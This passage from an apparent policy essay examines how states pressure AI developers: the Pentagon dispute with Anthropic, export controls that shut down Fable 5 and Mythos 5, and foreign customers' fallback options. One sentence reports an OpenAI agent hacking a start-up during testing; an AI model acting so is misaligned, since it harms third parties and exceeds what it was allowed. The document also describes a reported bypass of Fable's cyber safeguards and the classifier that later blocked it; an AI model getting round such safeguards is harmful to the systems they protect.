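Anthropic regained some bargaining power by building a new model. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and briefed officials across the government. Amodei held talks at the White House on 17 April that the company called productive. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing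 the company's models. In Eden and Molot's account, foreign manufacturers protected themselves in much the same way, by having a next investment that the host country wanted.

The dispute brought competitors business but also made their own position less secure. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

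Rival developers did not join Anthropic's refusal, though many people in the industry supported the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity, four technology trade groups, retired military officers and 149 former judges. These briefs could help Anthropic in court but could not stop OpenAI from selling its models to the Pentagon.

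### Courts as a constraint on the state

Judge Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, which is quick for a court, but some agencies had cut off Claude within hours. A customer that has already moved to another model may not come back when a judge allows it to. A developer that refuses the government can therefore lose some business before any court has considered whether the penalty is legal.

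Even so, the courts changed the outcome. Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and from every company that supplied the military. After the August and September rulings, the exclusion covered only the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them. Anthropic kept its access to civilian agencies and to the contractors' other business, which probably made up most of the threatened loss. In the known disputes between Chinese developers and officials, no court has protected a company in this way.

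The September decision gives the government more power in future negotiations, because a department that wants better terms can now cite it when threatening a supplier with designation. The majority treated a supplier's refusal of an essential contract term, together with its control over the model's behavior, as enough for a designation. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic in advance, reasoning that the company had since had a chance to object and had not changed Hegseth's mind.

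On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

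If the ruling stands, developers will have to consider it before negotiating with the Pentagon. A company that never sells to the military has less to fear from a designation than one whose model already runs on classified systems. Some developers may accept all lawful uses from the start, and others may stay out of defence work. Either choice would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers willing to tell it where they think their models are unsafe.

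## Developers as instruments of their home government

A country that relies on a foreign company is also exposed to that company's home government. Vernon (1981) returned to this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after*. Eden quotes his closing question, about what governments should do when companies on their territory serve as "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". A company can play this role unwillingly if disobeying its government would do it too much harm.

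Host governments have sometimes resisted. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and it did. France could enforce its order because the factory and the compressors were in France.

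*Sovereignty@Bay*, a later review of the literature from Vernon's era, argues that multinationals remain firmly rooted in national territorial jurisdiction. When customers reach an AI model over the internet, the territory that matters is usually American. If Anthropic switches a model off, a French minister can order the company's local staff to restore it, but the staff have no way to do so. Even when the model runs in a European data centre, the operator is often another American company, such as Amazon, which must also obey Washington.

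### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a state can turn this kind of dependence into power. They argue that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Liberal scholars had argued instead that global networks spread power around, since everyone depends on everyone else. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

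The state needs legal authority over a central hub and domestic institutions that let it use the hub to monitor others or exclude them. The two main cases show why both conditions matter. One is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. The United States and its allies could therefore use SWIFT both to monitor payments and to exclude banks, as long as they agreed.

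The United States could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off from the network. Farrell and Newman therefore expected it to use the network for surveillance but not to exclude other countries. American companies were also central to the internet, so market position alone cannot explain the difference.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In Strange's terms, a state with structural power over a hub can turn that power into relational power by threatening to close the hub unless its demand is met.

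### Is a hosted AI model a hub?

A hosted model suits the panopticon effect well because it runs on the provider's computers, so every request passes through them, often with confidential documents attached. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company needed the data to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and admits that the policy hurt the company with customers. Microsoft restricted its own access to Fable 5 over this policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

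The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when the data are stored abroad. A foreign ministry that sends its drafts to Claude therefore has some reason to worry, although the known events of June 2026 involved cutting off access, not demanding the requests foreign customers had sent.

The chokepoint effect depends on how easily customers can go elsewhere. Ordinary use of frontier models is spread over several companies, as Akimitsu's concentration index shows, so no single developer is as central as SWIFT. But the leading American developers all answer to the same government. If Washington closed one model, most foreign customers could switch to an American competitor within days, but if it closed all of the best American models, they would have to accept a weaker one. The hub is therefore the group of leading American developers, and Washington's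 power over it depends on being able to restrain each of them.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that export controls can work on such a service. It argues that controls need a physical chokepoint, where inspectors can follow serial numbers and visit warehouses. With a model on a server, there is no shipment to inspect, users can disguise their location, and an American can forward the answers to anyone.

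This is a good objection to selective exclusion, but it doesn't apply to a complete shutdown, which a developer can carry out in an evening. SWIFT can disconnect one named bank and keep serving the others, but in June 2026 Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. Its model was an effective chokepoint, but Anthropic could not close it to foreigners alone.

### The executive order of 2 June

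President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

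The scheme was voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. Trump had postponed the draft, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Both versions stated that they did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

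Under that sentence, the scheme created no licensing power, but the government could still use a power it already had under another law. Because agencies had until August to design the tests and the procedure, neither was ready when the first hard case came up ten days later.

### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

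On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called senior officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Windows Report relays a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the alarm himself. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

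Amazon's motives are unclear because it was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. It also sold Claude through its cloud service, so a serious attack using Fable could have damaged Amazon's reputation too. Whatever Amazon intended, the call shows how a relationship between two firms can set off a confrontation between one of them and the state.

Officials told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side recalls being told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department placing both models under export controls. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

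The letter required Anthropic to keep the models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not order a worldwide shutdown, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not an American tourist in Paris. Anthropic therefore switched the models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

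These few hours are unusually good evidence of why Anthropic complied. In the morning the company turned down a request to withdraw the model, and in the evening it obeyed a legal order with much the same effect. Its view of the model had not changed, since it publicly called the order a misunderstanding. But refusing had become much riskier, because a wilful breach of US export law can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

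### The government's security case

Mythos was the reason for the government's alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, an earlier version reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. If a bypass gave the public the same abilities through Fable, attackers could use them before hospitals, banks and government agencies repaired their systems.

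Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the bypass unlocked the model's full ability to attack computer systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official added that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first, so the government could strengthen its defences. On this view, the government had to act before anyone could prove how far the bypass went, because withdrawing the model after a cyberattack would not undo the damage.

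In Anthropic's very different account of the same report, the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic found in tests that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model the company tested could do this too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

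The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass exposed abilities that only Mythos had. The later evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish evidence of a wider bypass. Officials knew much less on 12 June, however, and a short pause would have been easier to defend than an order with no stated end.

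Fable's value as a chokepoint also depended on whether its capabilities were unique. If a Chinese model could already do everything described in Amazon's report, blocking foreigners from Fable kept very little from a hostile government. The controls could deny that government something important only if the bypass was as serious as officials feared.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sold chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere instead of particular customers.

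Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to people from every foreign country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither the rule nor the law settles whether a person who uses a model has received an export.

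Under US rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

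The government could reply that access might eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers, such as instructions needed to develop a restricted item, could count as controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

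Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after its Canadian teams lost access. It argued, among other things, that using a hosted model is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court had less reason to decide the question.

Farrell and Newman's theory holds that the United States needs suitable domestic institutions before it can exclude others, so the legal doubts matter. The June order suggests that an uncertain legal power can be enough when the company cannot wait for a court to rule. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's sanctions, but this time it negotiated. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, links the decision to negotiate to the company's planned share sale.

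Congress could create a clearer power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein, notes that Amodei made this case only days before the order and also asked for protection against arbitrary use of such a power.

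### The terms of restoration

The government gave way in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement also inconvenienced customers.

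The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls ended only after Anthropic had made several promises about security. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to lend staff for the tests, supply computing power for government research, report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with government partners before publishing them.

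Some of this continued nearly two years of voluntary testing, and Anthropic may have been willing to expand it anyway. But the company negotiated while its best models were off the market, which weakened its outside option considerably. The commitments to share information also create a little of the panopticon effect. Reports on attempted cyberattacks reveal far less than copies of every foreign customer's requests would, but the government now has a regular channel for learning how people misuse the models.

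The government's influence also outlasted its formal controls. On 30 June, when Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign partners could have it.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but only about 20 companies got access at first, and the government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

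OpenAI received a request rather than an export order. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without approval. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release.

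The general release followed on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A two-week delay is a small concession in return for good relations with a powerful government, so OpenAI and the government could have been bargaining as partners.

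The timing suggests that OpenAI complied under pressure. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost its two best models within hours. A person familiar with that case had told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. Quartz (2026) notes that the list of approved customers went well beyond the voluntary review in the June order. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. It could legally refuse, but it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

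The limits on GPT-5.6 also made the American chokepoint more convincing. If only Anthropic had been restricted, a foreign customer could have concluded that a second American supplier was enough protection. For a few days in late June, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model was open to the general public in any country.

### Direction or restraint?

At first sight, the June order made Anthropic an instrument of its home government, because the government directed how the company treated third parties. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers but stopped because it could not bear the consequences of disobeying.

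The difficulty is whether "direct" covers stopping a company from selling something, which governments do constantly. A regulator that withdraws an unsafe medicine also changes how the company treats its foreign customers, but it would be odd to call the company an instrument of foreign policy. If every restraint counted, nearly every exporter would be an instrument, and the term would be too broad to explain anything.

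A better test is whether the government wanted to change the third parties' position or only to remove a danger. The United States cut Iran off from international finance to get it to change its policies. In June 2026 Washington made no demand of Canada, Britain or Japan. No concession by them could have brought Fable back, but a change to the product did. On this evidence, the order was closer to a product recall than to sanctions.

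But the order restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, a British security researcher needed permission to use Fable, but an American criminal did not. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, would have needed permission too. When Mythos became available again, American organisations got access first. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than repairing a safeguard.

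The line between Americans and foreigners may have come more from the available law than from policy. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, Americans included. Export law gave them power only over foreigners, so they used that, probably knowing that the company could not easily tell the two groups apart. This explains the order of 12 June better than a plan to deprive allies does. It explains less well why American organisations got Mythos back first, although many of them run systems that Washington particularly wanted to protect.

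Restraint can therefore make a firm an instrument when the government uses that restraint to treat foreigners worse for its own purposes. Anthropic fits the literal definition in June 2026, but it is a weak example of a developer serving foreign policy. A strong example would be an order to cut off one country until it dropped a tax or changed its trade policy. The government could use the same legal tool for that, and the main technical obstacle, identifying users' nationality, is shrinking. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect this information, which could let it obey a narrower order next time without losing its American customers.

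Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that this will lead to different versions of the same model for different countries. A selective order would hurt a developer less than a complete shutdown, so the developer might resist less and the government might use the power more often.

### Anthropic's own rule of 2025

Anthropic had already turned away foreign customers without a government order. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, including a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to support China's military or to train competing models.

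The company later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, a substantial sum when its sales were running at about $5 billion a year. The administration was, if anything, loosening its policy at the time, having just agreed to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. Anthropic opposed such sales. It therefore seems to have acted on its own view of the danger and on a commercial interest in making its models harder to copy.

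To the Singaporean subsidiary, the two events look much the same, because in each an American company withdrew a service for reasons connected with rivalry between the United States and China. Vernon's word "conduit" covers both events, because it refers to the influence that reaches the host country. "Instrument" covers only the June order, because it also implies that the company would have acted differently if it could.

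The distinction still matters to a host government because the two risks call for different responses. A developer that excludes Chinese-owned companies on principle can state its rule in advance, and customers can check whether it applies to them, but no such rule can protect them from a government order that the developer does not expect. However, a reluctant developer may argue on the host's behalf in Washington, as Anthropic did in June, while a developer that agrees with its government will not.

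### Driving customers to build around the hub

Farrell and Newman recognise that states can overuse these tools and that their targets will respond. The R Street Institute calls the Fable order an "effective advertisement" for other nations to develop their own AI. Each use of a chokepoint reminds customers that it exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control of Fable with China's control of rare-earth magnets. After China restricted magnet exports in 2025, the Pentagon responded by buying its stake in MP Materials and guaranteeing the company's prices to build an American supply.

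Replacing a frontier model is harder. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, argues that countries other than the United States and China lack the chips, energy, capital and talent to develop frontier models, and that the frontier keeps advancing while they try to catch up. Leicht expects a cut-off to be rare because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and the exporting company's business for a long time. He still advises countries to run their most sensitive work on secure local systems and to keep a weaker developer, such as Mistral, available as a fallback.

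A hypothetical example shows why a European bank is more likely to keep a fallback than to abandon an American model entirely. The American model is worth 100 a year to the bank, and a local model is worth 80. If the American model were cut off, the disruption to work would cost the bank 200. Keeping a second model ready costs 5 a year and would reduce that loss to 50.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | American model alone | American model with a fallback | Local model |
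|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 96 | 94 | 80 |
| 10 percent | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 35 percent | 30 | 77.5 | 80 |

The bank relies on the American model alone if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below about 3 percent. Above that, it starts paying for a fallback, and it leaves the American model only if it thinks the chance is above 30 percent. A single short shutdown could easily push a cautious customer's estimate above 3 percent, but probably not above 30 percent.

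In the middle case, the American developer keeps the bank's business, so its sales figures show no damage. But the American government has lost three quarters of its power over the bank, because a cut-off would now cost the bank 50 instead of 200. Sales are therefore poor evidence of whether the June order weakened the chokepoint. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter gives no sign of a mass departure of customers, but it doesn't show how many had arranged an alternative.

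### Foreign governments and customers

Within two days, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the loss of Mythos and Fable as something that can happen with "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The article also found several foreign governments doubting whether they could depend on American AI. Carney's wording suggests he wants more suppliers, including American ones, rather than a break with the United States.

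Statements like this commit a government to little, and other pressures make it hard to isolate the effect of the June order. Chatham House had found that many governments were already looking for alternatives, and European leaders were also quarrelling with Washington over digital taxes and platform rules. A ministry would clearly be responding to the cut-off if it moved an important service to another supplier, or started paying for a fallback, and gave the shutdown as its reason.

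Businesses had the more immediate problem of losing tools they used, and Legion's lawsuit is the clearest public case of this happening to a foreign operation. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model. It also pointed out that multinational teams might have to stop sharing a tool with colleagues of certain nationalities. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10 to 30 percent more, and likens the difference to an insurance premium that Washington had made easier to justify.

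Mistral was Europe's obvious local fallback, but in December 2025 the US government had named it among the companies that could face restrictions in the dispute over digital rules. Mistral also needs chips that the US government controls, so a European customer that moved from Claude to Mistral would escape an order to Anthropic but would still depend on American hardware for Mistral's next model.

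### Open weights as an alternative

A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model regardless of government orders. Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the June order seemed to benefit Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Anthropic's tests partly supported this argument by showing that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the work in Amazon's report.

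Kimi matched Fable on one ordinary security task, but that does not make it Fable's equal overall. Leicht put open models at usually about a generation behind the frontier. That gap hardly matters for summarising documents or answering citizens' letters. It matters much more to a bank that wants to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a better model does. Countries had most reason to want Mythos for this kind of security work.

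Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per weight, the largest Kimi model would need the memory of at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold its weights. A large company can afford that, but a small firm would probably rent the model from a cloud provider, which might be American. The firm could then lose access if someone switched off the servers, even though nobody can recall the model itself.

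Open weights do not guarantee a supply of better models either. A Chinese developer can keep its next model private, and Leicht asks whether China would continue publishing models once other countries depended on them. This is a serious concern because Beijing has many ways to control its developers. A country that replaces Claude with Kimi is safe from a sudden shutdown but still depends on a foreign government for the next improvement.

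These limits make open models more useful as a fallback than as a replacement. Even as a fallback, they reduce what Washington could gain by threatening a cut-off. They also give Washington a reason to want good American open models, which would keep foreign customers on American technology, although it could never switch those models off.

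## Developers that bargain with several states at once

A developer can try to use one state's interest in it to get better treatment from another, much as a bank keeps a Chinese model as a fallback to protect itself against another supplier's government. If Britain wants Anthropic's researchers, for example, the US government might have to treat the company better to keep them. Companies have long used rival offers to get better terms for car factories, but AI developers have assets that governments can control in ways they never controlled car factories.

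### When a rival offer helps

A developer can play states against each other only if at least two of them want the same thing from it. The developer must also be able to move that thing, the states must believe that it would, and no state can have the power to veto the move.

Suppose a new data centre is worth 30 to a government, which can pass some of that value to the developer through tax breaks. If no other country wants the site, Nash's rule gives the developer half, or 15. If a second government would pay 20, that offer becomes the developer's outside option, and the developer gets 25. But if the developer's home state forbids the move, the second offer is worthless and the developer gets only 15. If everyone thinks there is a 50% chance of a veto, the offer is worth 10 and the developer gets 20, so a home state can weaken a developer's position abroad without using its veto.

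The conditions give different results for different parts of a company. For an American developer, they look roughly like this:

| What is at stake | Do several states want it? | Can the developer move it? | Who could stop the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Yes | Only with its chips, staff and money | The home state |
| Staff | Yes | New jobs easily, existing teams slowly | The host state, through visas |
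| Data centres | Yes | Until construction starts | The home state, through chip exports |
| Access to models | Yes | Within days | The home state, through export orders |
| Sales | Yes, as tax revenue and as a service | It can leave a market, but the customers stay behind | Usually nobody |

An American developer has the most freedom over where it creates new jobs. Washington has no general power to stop a company from hiring in London, and it has made foreign offices more attractive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to bring specialists into the United States. A Chinese developer has much less freedom, because Beijing restricts its leading researchers' travel.

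Moving a frontier developer's headquarters out of the United States would be very difficult. The company can change its registered address with some paperwork, but Redwood Research's argument about chips and emergency powers suggests that the United States could stop the rest of the company from moving.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic in March 2026 was an unprecedented move against an American company. British officials saw an opportunity. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, the technology ministry drew up proposals for Anthropic ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing of its shares in London and New York. The ministry planned to present them to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May. London's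 mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Amodei to offer the city as a "steadfast" base.

Anthropic took London office space for 800 people, about four times its headcount there, according to Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026). But Britain did not get the company's stock market listing, which one person familiar with the plans had called "the dream". Anthropic's shares began trading in New York that November, as Euronews reports in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company still wanted British investors' money and appointed an investment platform to reach them, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. This may have made matters worse for the London exchange. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warn that other American companies may skip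 a London listing if they can reach small British investors without one.

Neither the offer nor the quarrel with the Pentagon is likely to explain Anthropic's London office. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. OpenAI and Google were also expanding there, and the Pentagon had not blacklisted either of them. Constantin attributes the increase mainly to talent. In Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, also mentioned talent, along with British institutions that understand "what's at stake with AI safety". Her remark about institutions gives slightly more support to the dispute as a motive, but a company opening an office would probably praise its hosts anyway.

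Anthropic would count as a multi-state bargainer here only if the British offer had improved the company's terms in Washington, and there is no sign that it did. The Pentagon kept its designation of the company, and an office in London gave American officials little reason to reconsider, since Anthropic's data centres and most of its staff were staying in the United States.

Britain's hospitality gave it no influence over access to the models either. After the June 2026 cut-off, Downing Street spent several days asking Washington for an exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, cites a source who saw "zero chance" of one, and officials suggested that any relief would probably apply worldwide. Even British engineers in Anthropic's London office would have needed American permission to use its best models.

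### Competition for data centres

OpenAI has come closest to inviting governments to bid. Within about five months of launching OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it had announced projects or plans in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Britain, South Korea and Argentina. Other governments could see from each announcement that they had competition. OpenAI could also compare governments' offers of electricity and capital before it committed much of its own money.

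Washington could have blocked several of these projects by refusing to license the chips. It used that power to obtain matching investment in the United States from the UAE, so the home state took part of what the host was willing to pay. This case does not fit easily with the idea of a company playing states against each other, because OpenAI needed its own government's agreement to accept a valuable foreign offer.

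Developers have more freedom when they choose among American states. The federal government has no obvious reason to stop a company from choosing Texas over Ohio, and many states offer tax exemptions for data centres. Louisiana passed one in 2024, and Meta announced a $10 billion site there at the end of that year. Anthropic also seems to be looking for much of its new capacity in the United States. London Mercury's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays a June 2026 report that the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease data centres there. Some of the most intense bidding for developers may therefore take place within one country, where it does not free them from the national government's control.

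### Threats to leave a market

In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI law, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's threat to leave the EU was weak because the company would have lost its European customers, and competitors that stayed could have served them. Its quieter lobbying may have achieved more. Documents *Time* magazine published the following month showed OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its own were not inherently high-risk. Parliament's later draft took a similar position, although other companies had also argued for it.

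A competitor can weaken a firm's threat to withdraw from a country. In 2021, Google told the Australian parliament that it might withdraw its search engine if the country made it pay publishers for news. Microsoft publicly supported the law and offered to expand its search engine, Bing. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Meta had a stronger bargaining position in Canada two years later, because news was only a small part of what people did on Facebook. It blocked news there rather than pay for it, and kept the rest of its Canadian business.

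Developers have mostly followed Meta's approach in the EU by withholding particular products. Meta's licences for some Llama models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 but made it available in most of Europe only later. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that links such delays to privacy law. A developer loses much less by delaying a product than by leaving the market, so a threat to delay is more believable. But it can be hard to tell whether a company is making a threat or needs more time for its lawyers to check a product.

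On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, and its annual sales outside the United States would be about $23 billion if their share of revenue has not changed since 2025. Leaving the EU to avoid one maximum fine would make sense only if Europe were a very small part of that foreign business or if compliance were extremely expensive.

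The developers that signed the EU's code of practice presumably planned to stay in the EU, and the law still applies to Meta, which did not sign. According to Ekonomichna Pravda, a Ukrainian business news site, the EU did postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, a concession that developers got without leaving.

### Manus

Manus, a start-up founded in Wuhan and Beijing, tried to change its home state. In March 2025 it released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (O'Melveny, 2026), an American law firm's memorandum, notes that Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. Manus was not a frontier AI developer, because its agent ran on other companies' language models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Moving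 should therefore have been easier for Manus than for a frontier developer, since it had no large data centres to leave behind.

In the summer of 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. The move helped it with both the American government, whose rules restricted investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Chinese government, whose rules limited what a start-up could transfer abroad. In December Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain.

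Beijing began looking into the deal almost immediately. In March 2026 it barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. O'Melveny calls it the first time China had used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to undo a completed deal.

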